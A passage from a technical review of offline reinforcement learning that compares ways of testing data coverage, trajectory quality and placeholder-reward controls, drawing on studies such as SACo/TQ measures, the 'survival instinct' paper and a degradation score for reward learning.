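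Their own method, OOO, first explores with a bonus for unfamiliar states. It then trains a new policy offline on everything collected so far, using only the task reward. The scores below come after online practice of 1.5 million steps for AntMaze and half a million for the other two tasks.

| Incomplete log | IQL | OOO with IQL | PEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, goal area missing | 0 | 21 | 29 |
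| Maze2D, three areas missing | 127 | 217 | −2 |
| Hammer, first 20 frames only | 6 | 104 | 6 |

PEX also continues learning online. Because every agent could collect new data, these numbers measure recovery from a gap in the data, not how a purely offline policy would score. IQL's 0 on AntMaze is still informative because IQL did not learn to reach the missing goal even after 1.5 million steps of practice.

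Mark and colleagues could easily have added a control to the Maze2D experiment. They could have deleted only the two unrelated areas, then removed data at random until the dataset was the same size as after the full cut. This would leave the area around the goal intact, so the difference in results between the two cuts would measure how much that area matters.

### What carries over to relabelled rewards

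All these experiments judged policies by the original task reward, and Roy and colleagues state that they did no relabelling. The results apply most directly to rewards that come from a written rule. Removing data doesn't change the reward a rule gives to the remaining transitions, so a cut can harm only the policy's training, as it did in these experiments. The list of important regions doesn't carry over, because Li and colleagues chose strips on the way to one goal. A rule that rewards a different goal could make those strips irrelevant and another part of the maze essential.

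With a fitted reward, the loss could be larger or smaller than the published losses. Refitting on the cut log could increase the loss by changing rewards far from the gap. It could also hide the damage, for instance if the refitted model gives a low reward to everything beyond the gap and the policy never tries to cross. Separating these effects requires something like the four-run design, which none of the four studies ran.

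The nearest published case is the ORIL baseline in the paper by Wang and colleagues. ORIL fits a reward model to the labelled log, uses it to label additional data, and trains a policy on both. Wang and colleagues had deleted transitions from the labelled log, so the reward model apparently never saw those transitions. The method of Yu, Kumar and colleagues sets the missing rewards to zero instead. With expert data added, ORIL scored lower than this method on HalfCheetah (13.7 against 39.1), higher on Hopper (32.3 against 17.1) and about the same on Walker2d (8.4 against 7.2).

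These scores can't show how the cut affected the reward model, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure its predictions or fit a second model to the uncut log. Fitting that second model and retraining on the same transitions with its labels would provide a comparison and take little extra work.

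## Restricting or mixing the behaviour policies

Most logs come from several behaviour policies, such as those of different hospitals, human operators or successive stages of a program's training. Researchers can therefore vary coverage by changing which policies contribute data. They can leave out one logging policy at a time, mix a source that covers a target policy well with one that covers it badly, or replace data collected for a task with data from free exploration. These methods don't require defining a region of the state space. But policies differ in skill as well as in the states they visit, so changing the sources usually changes both the quality of the logged behaviour and its coverage.

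### Measuring coverage and quality separately

Schweighofer and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed one measure for each property. State-action coverage (SACo) compares the number of different state-action pairs in a log, $u(\mathcal D)$, with the number in a reference log of the same size from the same environment:

$$\text{SACo}(\mathcal D)=\frac{u(\mathcal D)}{u(\mathcal D_{\text{ref}})}$$

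Their reference was the full record of a learner's online training, which they expected to be the most varied log available. Trajectory quality (TQ) places the average return of the logged trajectories, $G_{\text{log}}$, on a scale that runs from the average return of a very weak policy, $G_{\text{weak}}$, to that of an expert, $G_{\text{exp}}$:

$$\text{TQ}=\frac{G_{\text{log}}-G_{\text{weak}}}{G_{\text{exp}}-G_{\text{weak}}}$$

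Suppose a maze log contains 600 different state-action pairs and the reference log contains 1,200, so the SACo is 0.5. The logged policies were heading for the north exit. Under a reward for reaching it, their average return is 64, compared with 10 for a random policy and 70 for an expert, so the TQ is (64 − 10)/(70 − 10), or 0.9. Someone then relabels the log with a reward for reaching the south exit. A random policy still earns 10 and an expert on the new task earns 70, but the logged trajectories earn only 13 on average. The TQ falls to 0.05, close to a random policy's 0, while the SACo stays at 0.5 because relabelling changes no state or action.

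The expert in the TQ formula also has to change with the reward. If researchers kept the returns of the old expert, which walks to the north exit, the denominator would be close to zero and the TQ would be meaningless. When a fitted model supplies the rewards, researchers should compute TQ under both the true and the relabelled reward, because refitting the model can raise or lower the TQ under the relabelled reward without any change in behaviour.

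SACo also needs care in an ablation, because it can rise as the log loses pairs if the reference shrinks too. Suppose a log of 100,000 transitions has 500 distinct state-action pairs and its reference has 1,000, giving a SACo of 0.50. Thinning the log to 1,000 transitions leaves 300 pairs, while a reference of that size has 450. SACo rises to 0.67 although the log has lost 200 pairs. Keeping the original reference gives 0.30, which is more useful for measuring the loss.

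Schweighofer and colleagues built 150 logs in six environments, using random, expert, noisy expert, mixed and full-training data, and trained 6,750 policies on them with the original rewards. Plain imitation worked well only when TQ was high. DQN-family methods, which have no protection against unlogged actions, needed high SACo. CQL and two other methods that keep the policy near the logged behaviour did well when either measure was high. However, the study compared whole logs, and expert logs generally had high TQ and low SACo, while random logs had the reverse. Schweighofer and colleagues also scored the best policy found at any point during training, which requires a simulator and makes unstable methods look better than they would be in practice.

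### Leaving out one logging policy

In a leave-one-policy-out test, researchers delete every trajectory from one policy and retrain, then restore the data and repeat with the next policy. They need to know which policy produced each trajectory. For a log such as D4RL's medium-replay, they can group neighbouring stages of the learner's training and leave out one group at a time. Each run needs a control that removes the same number of transitions, chosen at random from all the policies.

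Leaving out one policy at a time measures only what that policy contributes beyond the others. If two policies both use the only doorway in a maze, the doorway stays in the log when either one is left out, so neither appears to matter, even though leaving out both would remove the route from the log. Researchers should therefore count how many policies visit each important region, and also leave out heavily overlapping policies in pairs.

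Removing a policy's data also changes the average behaviour that a pessimistic learner stays close to. If that policy performed worse than the others, the remaining data are better on average, so a learner that mostly imitates may improve even though the dataset covers fewer states and actions.

Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) give an example of this from factory scheduling in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*. In their problems, a program assigns the operations of many jobs to machines and tries to finish everything as early as possible. They collected logs from simple dispatching rules, from a genetic algorithm, from both together and from random choices. On these logs they trained several offline learners, including their own method CDQAC, which uses the same penalty as CQL. The gaps below are the percentages by which the resulting schedules were longer than the best known ones.

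| Source of the log | Trajectories per problem | SACo | TQ | Gap, CDQAC | Gap, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatching rules | 16 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 12.3 | 29.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 2.96 | 0.89 | 13.1 | 13.9 |
| Both | 216 | 3.96 | 0.81 | 11.3 | 22.4 |
| Random choices | 100 | 7.70 | 0.58 | 10.7 | 21.9 |

Leaving the dispatching rules out of the combined log removes 16 of 216 trajectories, about 7%. Coverage falls from 3.96 to 2.96, and average quality rises from 0.81 to 0.89. The imitator improves by 8.5 points, while CDQAC gets worse by 1.8. A test of only one method would therefore miss that the dispatching data hurt the imitator but help CDQAC.

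The result for CDQAC is the less certain of the two, because its standard deviations on these logs were between 1.3 and 2.1 points. In a separate comparison that trained only on the smallest problems, the dispatching, genetic and combined logs all gave a gap of 11.9. There was no matched-size control either, although randomly removing 7% of such a repetitive log would probably have had little effect.

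### What a count of unique pairs misses

The count of different state-action pairs does not depend on how often each pair appears in the log. A log with 100 different pairs has a count of 100 whether each pair makes up 1% of the data, or one pair makes up 90% and the others about 0.1% each.

Entropy distinguishes the two logs. If $\rho(s,a)$ is the share of the data at each pair, the effective number of pairs is

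$$\exp\left(-\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\ln\rho(s,a)\right)$$

This gives 100 for the even log and about 2.2 for the uneven one. Schweighofer and colleagues derived SACo as a simple substitute for this entropy in deterministic environments, and their main findings looked similar with either measure. But entropy also doesn't account for which pairs a good policy needs. If the useful route consists of ten pairs, a log can have high entropy and still contain very few examples of each. With continuous states, almost every logged pair is unique, so the count mostly measures the size of the log.

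Van Remmerden and colleagues tried to measure the density of logged data near a good policy directly. For each scheduling problem, they took the best of a policy's 1,000 attempts as a near-optimal reference. They used a trained network to map the reference and logged transitions to vectors, then computed the average distance from the reference transitions to their ten nearest logged neighbours. A short distance means the log has plenty of data close to the reference schedule.

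The random log had by far the highest SACo but ranked third of the four on this measure. The rank correlation with CDQAC's gap was −0.95 for SACo ($p = 0.0006$), so broader logs tended to go with better schedules. It was 0.58 for the distance ($p = 0.14$) and 0.16 for TQ ($p = 0.71$). These results do not show that density is the better predictor, but they are also only weak evidence that it is unimportant. The average distances all lay between 0.029 and 0.033, and if every log has enough data near the good schedules, density cannot explain why some logs work better than others. The p-values also correspond to only about eight logs.

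The SACo figures also partly reflect dataset size. They all use the dispatching log as the reference, whereas the original definition uses a reference the same size as the log being measured. The random log had 6.25 times as many trajectories as the dispatching log and 7.7 times as many different state-action pairs, so much of its advantage in coverage may come from having more data. Size probably doesn't fully explain why CDQAC learned better schedules from the random log, because it did worse on the genetic algorithm's log, which was twice as large.

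### Mixing two sources in fixed proportions

A mixture experiment changes coverage gradually. Researchers draw a share $\lambda$ of the log from a source that covers the target policy well and a share $1-\lambda$ from one that covers it poorly, and keep the total size fixed. If the well-covering source is the target policy $\pi$ itself, the log's distribution is

$$\mu_\lambda=\lambda\,d^{\pi}+(1-\lambda)\,d^{\text{off}}$$

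where $d^{\text{off}}$ is the occupancy of the other source. At least a share $\lambda\,d^{\pi}(s,a)$ of the log lies at each pair, so the concentrability coefficient is at most $1/\lambda$. It is at most 2 when half the data come from the target policy and at most 10 when a tenth do. When the share reaches zero the limit disappears, and the coefficient may be infinite. Few other designs give researchers such direct control over the coefficient.

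Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, used this design in variants of the Hopper task. They studied how to choose between candidate simulators, or between value functions computed from them, when estimating the return of a given policy. The candidates differed in gravity, and the log was the only evidence of which one matched the real environment. For the coverage test, they fixed one target policy, collected one dataset with it and another with a very different policy, and mixed the two in varying proportions to make logs of 3,200 transitions. They then measured the error in the estimated return, which fell for most selection methods as $\lambda$ rose from near zero.

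Their error bounds for two of the selection methods scale with $\sqrt{C/n}$ and $C/\sqrt n$ respectively, where $n$ is the size of the log and $C$ is an average or maximum concentrability coefficient, which is larger when coverage is worse. If the other source never visits the target policy's pairs, reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 raises $C$ from 1 to 10. Restoring the original guarantee then takes 10 times as much data for the first method and 100 times as much for the second.

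This is a clean test because the environment, the candidates and the target policy stay the same, and the simulator gives the correct answer. The skill of the logging policies does not matter in itself, since no policy is learning from them. But this also means that the experiment tests only evaluation methods, not training on the mixtures. Liu and colleagues also kept the reward function fixed, so the experiment does not directly test the effect of errors in relabelled rewards.

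The same design is harder to interpret in policy learning. If the target policy earns 100 and the other source earns 0, reducing $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the average return in the log from 50 to 10. An imitator would get worse for that reason alone. Choosing another source with an equally high return keeps the average constant but creates a different problem. If the target policy goes left around an obstacle and the other source takes an equally good route to the right, lowering $\lambda$ reduces coverage of the left route, but the learner can take the right one. Evaluation doesn't have this problem because the policy is fixed in advance.

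Training an imitator on every mixture at least shows how much of the change in performance follows from the average quality of the data. If the offline learner's performance falls by about as much as the imitator's, average quality is enough to explain the decline. If only the imitator's performance falls, the offline learner is using something in the data that average quality doesn't measure.

Researchers should also define $\lambda$ as a share of transitions. Suppose an expert's walking episodes last 1,000 steps and a random policy falls after 20. A log of 80 random and 20 expert trajectories then contains 1,600 random and 20,000 expert transitions, so 93% of the data come from the expert even though 80% of the trajectories are random.

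### Exploratory data with new rewards

Task-directed data densely covers the route to one goal. Exploratory data spreads the same number of transitions over many places, which is useful when the reward is not yet known. Suppose there are 100 state-action pairs and the best policy for a task divides its time equally among five of them. A log from that policy has a concentrability coefficient of 1, and a log that visits all 100 pairs equally has a coefficient of 20. If relabelling makes a different five pairs optimal, the first log's coefficient becomes infinite, while the second's stays at 20.

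Santos, Carvalho and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation*, recommend high-entropy data on similar grounds. When the important regions are unknown, an even spread limits how bad the worst case can be. From experiments with two offline learners, they conclude more moderately that some diversity and some closeness to the optimal policy are both desirable.

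ExORL, described in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats and colleagues, 2022), is the closest experiment to this kind of relabelling. The researchers had agents explore simulated environments without a task reward, then relabelled the transitions with the rewards of new tasks and trained policies offline. Ordinary off-policy learners performed well on these data without special protection against unlogged actions. That fits the DQN results of Schweighofer and colleagues, since broad data leave fewer unlogged actions to overestimate. In *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that ExORL compared only exploratory data with data from task-specific agents, so it does not separate the effects of the properties in which such logs vary.

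The benefit of exploratory data also depends on how a learner turns values into actions. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, trained IQL value functions and derived policies from them in several ways. One was weighted imitation, IQL's usual final step. Another, a constrained policy gradient, instead moves the policy's actions towards higher estimated values and penalises departures from the logged behaviour. The study's ExORL logs came from agents that sought novelty, and the scores are averages over different amounts of training data.

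| Log and task | Weighted imitation | Constrained policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ExORL, walker running | 99 | 191 |
| ExORL, cheetah running | 71 | 101 |
| D4RL, Hopper medium | 53 | 52 |
| D4RL, Walker2d medium | 73 | 81 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. Changing how the policy was derived nearly doubled the score on the exploratory walker data but made little difference on D4RL's task-directed data. Researchers using only weighted imitation might have blamed the exploratory data for a poor policy when much of the problem was the learning algorithm.

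To compare coverage with quality, Park and colleagues collected new logs from expert policies, adding different amounts of random noise to their actions. More noise makes the logged behaviour worse but takes the agent into more of the states around the expert's route. They trained IQL agents on a large AntMaze and on a task in which a robot hand turns a pen, with eight seeds each. Performance generally improved as coverage increased, even though the actions were worse.

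Another of their experiments may explain this. They trained agents offline, let them continue learning in the simulator, and measured how far their actions were from an expert's. In many tasks, the extra training reduced the error only in states that the agent itself visited. The error in logged states stayed flat, which suggests that the agents had already learned most of what they could about those states. Park and colleagues therefore recommend broad data, particularly around the states that an optimal policy is likely to visit. Relabelling the rewards can change the optimal policy, so a log with wide coverage around the old optimal route may have none around the new one.

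### Reward-free learners on restricted data

Sobal and colleagues varied the data more systematically, using learners trained without rewards and given a goal only at test time. In their main environment, a dot moves between two rooms joined by a single door. Their standard log had 3 million transitions, and in each episode the dot started at a random place and drifted in a random direction. They varied the size of the log, the length of the episodes and the share of episodes in which the dot moved completely at random.

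They also built a log of the same size in which no trajectory went through the door, compared with about 35% of the standard trajectories. Every test required the agent to go through the door. The table gives the percentage of tests in which the agent reached its goal, averaged over three seeds.

| Method | Standard log | No door crossings |
|---|---|---|
| GCBC (imitation with goals) | 86.0 | 8.4 |
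| CRL | 89.3 | 14.7 |
| GCIQL (IQL with goals) | 93.6 | 22.0 |
| HIQL | 96.4 | 26.3 |
| PLDM (planning with a learned model) | 79.6 | 34.4 |
| HILP | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The first four methods train a policy to reach goals taken from the logged trajectories, and all of them lost at least 70% of their success rate. No trajectory in the restricted log crosses between the rooms, so these policies were never trained to reach a goal in the other room. HILP instead learns a map in which the distance between two states reflects the number of steps between them, and a policy for moving in any direction on that map. It apparently joined the two rooms correctly. But its perfect score is extrapolated, because no logged trajectory shows that the agent can pass through the door, and the log could have looked the same if the door had been locked during data collection.

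The random-movement test shows that coverage of state-action pairs is sometimes the wrong thing to measure. Completely random episodes stay close to where they start. In an environment 64 pixels wide, the greatest distance between two points on a trajectory averaged about 10 pixels, compared with 28 in the standard data. Because the episodes start everywhere and can move in any direction, the log should still cover the rooms well, and its SACo would probably be about as high as the standard data's. Yet the four goal-reaching methods did worse as the share of random episodes grew, while HILP and PLDM were the most robust. Shortening the episodes from 91 steps to 16, with the total number of transitions almost unchanged, also made goal-reaching methods fail. Both kinds of log lacked examples of distant goals, so the failures are poor evidence of harm from missing state-action pairs.

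No method was the most robust to every restriction. PLDM did best on small logs, succeeding in almost half the tests with only a few thousand transitions. HILP needed more data than the other methods, although it scored perfectly when the log contained no door crossings. When Sobal and colleagues reversed the task, so that agents trained on the standard log had to avoid a pursuer, PLDM did better than HILP. The environments were simple and each result rests on three seeds, so this ordering may not hold on real robots.

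*Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data* (Jeen et al., 2024) studied similar methods on small or narrow logs. The methods performed worse there, but adding pessimism improved their performance without reducing it on large, varied logs. A method that looks fragile in a coverage ablation may therefore lack pessimism, a safeguard that other offline learners already have.

### When quality could explain the result

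Together, these studies suggest that broader data often lead to better policies, even if the logged behaviour is worse on average, provided the reward is right and the learner can make use of varied actions. The best evidence comes from comparisons in which the data with broader coverage were of lower quality. Adding noise to an expert lowers the quality of the data, so quality can't explain why the policies trained on them improved. Similarly, CDQAC did better when trained on random schedules than on the genetic algorithm's much better schedules.

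When a dataset's coverage and quality rise or fall together, either could explain a change in performance. The full record of a learner's training contains both varied behaviour and many good trajectories, so a policy trained on it could do well because of either. Similarly, if researchers leave out data from a policy that was both the most skilled and the only one to visit some region, a drop in performance could come from the loss of quality or of coverage.

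Broadening coverage can also reduce the share of useful data. Roy and colleagues found that adding random transitions to AntMaze logs lowered scores, whereas Park and colleagues got better results from noisy experts in a similar maze. The experiments used different learners, but where the extra coverage fell may explain part of the difference, because a noisy expert mostly explores around a good route, while a random walker covers whatever is near its starting point.

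In the scheduling study, Van Remmerden and colleagues also tested how far the benefit of broad data depends on the reward. The standard reward is minus the time that each decision adds to the schedule, which matches the final objective exactly. They replaced every negative reward with −1, so a decision that added one minute received the same penalty as one that added fifty, but still judged the policies by the length of the finished schedule. With training on the smallest problems, the gap rose from 11.6 to 20.5 on random data and from 11.9 to 17.6 on the genetic algorithm's data. Random data went from the best of the four sources to the worst. The standard deviations under the cruder reward were between 2 and 5 points, so the new ranking is uncertain, but broad data no longer had a clear advantage. With a less accurate reward, broad data may even do harm, because they give the learner more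 ways to optimise for the wrong goal.

Random data also lost their small lead when each trajectory had a 10% chance of ending at every step. These problems have about 50 steps, so only about one trajectory in 200 would reach the end. The gap rose to 39.1 on random data, against 27.4 on the dispatching log. The benefit of random data in scheduling may therefore not carry over to tasks like Hopper, where early endings are common because a random policy soon falls over.

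Researchers can use relabelling to hold quality constant while coverage varies. TQ depends on the reward and SACo doesn't, so with a rule-based reward they can try many goals and keep those for which a broad log and a narrow log have about the same TQ. If the two logs are also the same size, differences between the trained policies can't come from size or average return. Researchers should still check how well each log covers the route to each chosen goal, because a narrow log can happen to contain exactly the right route.

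## Checking with placeholder rewards whether the data alone produce the behaviour

If researchers delete half of a relabelled log and retraining still produces an equally good policy, the relabelled reward may not be the reason. The log may contain mostly competent behaviour, and a pessimistic learner that stays close to it could do well under any reward. Researchers can check this by retraining on the same transitions with a placeholder reward, such as zero everywhere. If that policy does about as well, the result is reward-insensitive and provides little evidence that the relabelled reward still works when data are missing.

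In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) fitted rewards to pairwise preferences and trained policies with advantage-weighted regression (AWR), which imitates logged actions and gives more weight to those that led to higher returns. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, their best-known variant scored 93.5 in a small maze and 93.6 on Hopper medium. When they replaced every reward with the average over the log, the scores were about 13 in the maze and 104 on Hopper. The fitted reward therefore explains most of the maze score. On Hopper, the constant reward did better than the fitted one, so the score of 93.6 is not evidence that the reward model had learned anything about the task.

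### How a pessimistic learner can succeed with the wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this happens. (They are a different group from Li, Zhan and colleagues, who cut strips out of the AntMaze logs.) Their argument begins with pessimism. A pessimistic learner assigns low values to actions that lead out of the data, so it prefers policies that can stay inside the data for a long time. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, and prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem:

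$$\max_\pi\; J_{\tilde r}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le 0$$

Here $J_{\tilde r}(\pi)$ is the return under the logged reward $\tilde r$, which may be wrong. The cost $c(s,a)$ is 1 if the state-action pair is outside the support and 0 if it is inside. Because $c$ is never negative, a policy satisfies the constraint only if it never leaves the support. The constraint follows from the learner's guarantee rather than being written into the algorithm. That guarantee has to hold even if every unlogged action has a very low reward.

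One of the tested learners allows values as low as −200 when $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Suppose it assigns that value to leaving the data. A policy that earns the maximum reward of 1 for ten steps and then leaves is worth about −171. A policy that stays inside the data and earns the minimum reward of −1 forever is worth −100, so the learner selects it. Discounting reduces the penalty for leaving later, so a policy that leaves after 200 steps at the maximum reward is worth about +60.

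The next premise is that nearly every policy that stays within the logged data also does the task well, so this constraint alone rules out most bad policies. Li and colleagues call this positive data bias. To define it, they fix a class of possible rewards and consider the approximate solutions of the constrained problem for each one. The bias is $1/\epsilon$ if every such solution has a true return within about $\epsilon$ of the optimal policy's.

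When both premises hold, any reward in the class gives a nearly optimal policy. The argument also requires the log to cover an optimal policy, and it does not account for how hard it may be to find a policy that stays inside the data. Pessimism is a property of the algorithm, so whether the argument applies in a given case depends mostly on the log.

One common source of positive bias is length bias, where longer trajectories are better. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a gridworld that contains lava and a key, which is the goal. Trajectories that touch the lava end early, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there forever. The learner starts with pessimistic values, so it treats any trajectory that ends early as bad and heads for the key even when the reward is zero, random or negated. An imitator trained on the same log fails because it also copies the actions that led to the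 early endings.

Data from an optimal policy have positive bias for a simpler reason: a learner can stay within the data only by following that policy. Data from a good but suboptimal policy may lack this bias. For example, if an expert driver very occasionally swerves into a ditch, the swerve is within the data's support. An imitator would rarely copy it, but a learner trained on a negated reward could choose it every time.

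### Results with zero, random and negated rewards

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents, including those for tuning. On D4RL, they used all five datasets for each of the three walking robots and ran ten seeds per result. They replaced the true reward with zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, or its negation. The five learners were IQL, CQL, two methods with formal guarantees of pessimism (ATAC and PSPI), and the Decision Transformer, a sequence model that imitates trajectories with a requested return.

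The table gives ATAC's scores. Before training on the wrong rewards in Hopper and Walker2d, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which the robot falls, so the table has a second column for the true reward with the same deletion. HalfCheetah needed no deletion because its episodes never end early.

| Log | Imitation | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
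| Hopper random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Hopper medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d expert | 108.3 | 110.2 | 110.3 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| HalfCheetah medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | – | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | – | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On Hopper medium, training with each of the three wrong rewards worked slightly better than training with the true one and far better than imitation. This log has a strong length bias, because the robot's score is almost proportional to how long it stays up. On Walker2d expert, the choice of reward made almost no difference.

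The reward mattered much more on medium-replay, where the logged behaviour is varied and includes many ways to stay upright. Trained on this log, PSPI kept the Hopper up for the full 1,000 steps with either reward, but scored only 31.0 with the negated reward, compared with 101.4 with the true one. The true reward depends on both staying upright and moving forward, so the low-scoring policy must have stayed upright without making much progress.

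On HalfCheetah medium, every trajectory lasts 1,000 steps, so there is no length bias. The wrong rewards gave about the same score as imitation, and the true reward added 8 points. On medium-expert, half the data come from a weaker policy, and ATAC with a wrong reward performed about as well as that policy.

Training with the negated reward can reveal an influence of the reward that training with the zero reward does not. On HalfCheetah medium-expert, CQL scored 75.2 with the true reward, 81.2 with the zero reward and 42.4 with the negated reward. CQL evidently responds to the reward, but on this log the true reward did not lead it to better behaviour than the zero reward did. The Decision Transformer scored between 78.3 and 81.1 under all four rewards, which is much better evidence of insensitivity than CQL's scores with the true and zero rewards alone.

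In the label-thinning experiment by Zhang and colleagues, IQL reached 80% of its full return on HalfCheetah medium-replay with only 600 to 700 labels. It might have done so with no labels at all, because Li and colleagues' IQL agents, trained on the same log, scored 36.1 with every reward set to zero, about 83% of the 43.7 they scored with the true reward. That would explain why the choice of labels mattered only at the 95% target, although the two groups' training settings may have differed.

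Goal-reaching tasks gave mixed results. Li and colleagues built a log of 110 trajectories for each of 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark. ATAC's success rate at inserting a peg was 82% with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the negated reward, compared with 58% for imitation. Its success rate at inserting an object by hand fell from 80% with the true reward to 36% with zero reward.

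How these logs record endings matters a great deal. Li and colleagues marked a reached goal as a terminal state, which the learner treats as safe forever, and recorded failures as time-outs after 500 steps, with no data after that point. In the original benchmark, every trajectory lasts 500 steps whether it succeeds or fails, and they note that such data would generally have no positive bias.

### Deleting falls and the failures of CQL

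In D4RL, a fall ends the episode with a terminal flag, so the learner is trained as if nothing happens afterwards. Falling over then counts as a way to stay inside the data, and the survival instinct does not discourage it. For this reason, Li and colleagues deleted the falls from the Hopper and Walker2d logs when they used wrong rewards. They had to delete the whole transitions because D4RL records no valid next state for them.

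This changes the log as well as the reward, and for some learners the change in the log does most of the damage.

| Log and learner | True reward | True reward, falls deleted | Zero reward, falls deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Walker2d medium-expert, CQL | 109.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Walker2d medium, IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 |
| Hopper expert, IQL | 110.3 | 24.3 | 66.7 |

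On Walker2d medium, CQL scores just as badly with the true reward as with the zero reward once the falls are deleted, so the gap between the outer columns is not evidence that it needs the true reward. Li and colleagues suggest that value estimates become less stable without terminal flags. IQL did better with the zero reward than with the true reward on the altered logs. Deleting the falls had little effect on ATAC and PSPI, which makes their results easier to interpret, except on Hopper random. There, the deletion raises ATAC's score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8, which accounts for most of the zero reward's apparent advantage.

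A placeholder run needs exactly the same transitions and terminal flags as the run it is meant to check. Deleting falls removes a small region of the data and adds knowledge of the task, since someone has to decide that falling is bad. This steers the policy in much the same way as a reward would.

Li and colleagues also used such a cut on purpose. They took 16 logs from the safety benchmark SafetyGymnasium, deleted every transition with a safety cost, and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest with the original task rewards. ATAC kept within the benchmark's cost limit on 9 of the 16 logs. It exceeded the limit on all four tasks that involve circling, and on three others. They used only three seeds and didn't run ATAC on the uncut logs, so it's unclear how much safer the deletion made the policies.

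### The degradation score

Shin and colleagues measured how much performance AWR loses without an informative reward. They trained it on 17 D4RL logs with the true reward, with zero everywhere, and with the log's average reward everywhere, using three seeds each. Their degradation score is

$$\frac{\max\{J_{\text{true}}-\max(J_{\text{average}},J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}}),\,0\}}{J_{\text{true}}-\min(J_{\text{average}},J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{random}})}$$

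where each $J$ is a true return. A score near 100% means that the uninformative baselines lose nearly all the benefit of training on the true reward. The table gives raw returns, which are not on the D4RL scale.

| Log | True | Average | Zero | "Random" | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3% |
| HalfCheetah random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0% |
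| HalfCheetah expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0% |
| Hopper medium | 1152.1 | 1192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0% |

On Maze2d-umaze, the best baseline scores 47.9 below training with the true reward, and the worst scores 54.9 below. The ratio of these gaps is about 87%, in line with the published figure. The maze data consist of journeys to random goals, so staying close to the data does not lead to any particular goal. On Hopper medium, training with the average reward gave a better result than training with the true reward, which makes the ratio zero.

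The "random" baseline is −285.8 for all five HalfCheetah logs. Policies trained on random rewards would have scored differently from log to log, so this is almost certainly the score of a random policy. This fits another table in the paper, which uses a scale on which a random policy scores 0. Li and colleagues cite the study as evidence that AWR can learn well from random or zero rewards, but its experiments seem to have used only zero and constant rewards.

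The random policy has a large effect on the percentage. On HalfCheetah random, the score is 59.3/296.8, or 20%. Without the random policy, the denominator would be 60.4 and the score 98%. Leaving it out would not improve the formula, because HalfCheetah medium would then go from 2.5% to 56% even though the average reward reached 97% of the true-reward return. The formula needs a fixed floor, and a random policy is a sensible one. The earlier version, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), divided by the size of the true-reward return instead. With the same runs, this gave 45.9% for the maze and 539.1% for HalfCheetah random.

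A degradation of 0% can have several causes. On Hopper medium, using a zero reward lost about 17% of the gap between the true-reward policy and a random one, but the formula counts only the best baseline. On HalfCheetah expert, AWR did badly with every reward. Its return of 467.8 was about a ninth of the 4,096 it reached on the medium log. The true reward made no difference on the expert log, but there was also no good behaviour to explain. Researchers should report the returns alongside the percentage.

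### When a zero reward amounts to imitation

AWR multiplies the imitation loss for each logged action by $\exp((R-V)/\beta)$, where $R$ is the return that followed, $V$ is the estimated value of the state, and $\beta$ is a temperature. If every reward is zero, $R$ and $V$ are both zero and every weight is 1. Shin and colleagues point out that AWR then becomes plain imitation. One could object that a zero reward replaces the algorithm with a different one, and that we learn nothing from it about how the original works.

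The objection is right about the explanation, but the control is still valid. If a policy trained on the relabelled reward does no better than imitation, the reward has not improved the score, whatever the mechanism. But success with a zero reward is not by itself evidence of a survival instinct. IQL also ends with weighted imitation, and in Li and colleagues' experiments it scored 53.1 on Hopper medium with a zero reward, against 53.3 for imitation. Imitation can't explain ATAC's score of 94.0 on the same log. To tell a survival instinct from imitation, researchers need to run imitation alongside the placeholder reward.

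A nonzero constant doesn't have this problem, but it can carry information about the task, because AWR then favours actions from longer trajectories if the constant is positive and from shorter ones if it is negative. The average reward did better than zero on all five Hopper logs, with the largest gap on medium (1,192.8 against 963.6). On HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length, neither was consistently better. A constant is therefore uninformative about the task only when episode length doesn't vary with behaviour.

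Random rewards avoid exact imitation, but their scale matters. If the relabelled rewards run from 0 to 10 and the random ones from 0 to 1, the same pessimism penalty is ten times as large relative to the rewards in the control. Shuffling the relabelled rewards among the transitions keeps their scale and distribution but removes their link with behaviour.

### Labelling only the missing rewards with zero

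UDS, a method from Yu, Kumar and colleagues, also uses zero rewards, but only for unlabelled transitions. Labelled transitions keep their true rewards, so the learner still receives information about the task. Li and colleagues describe UDS as giving unlabelled transitions the minimum reward, which is zero when rewards can't be negative.

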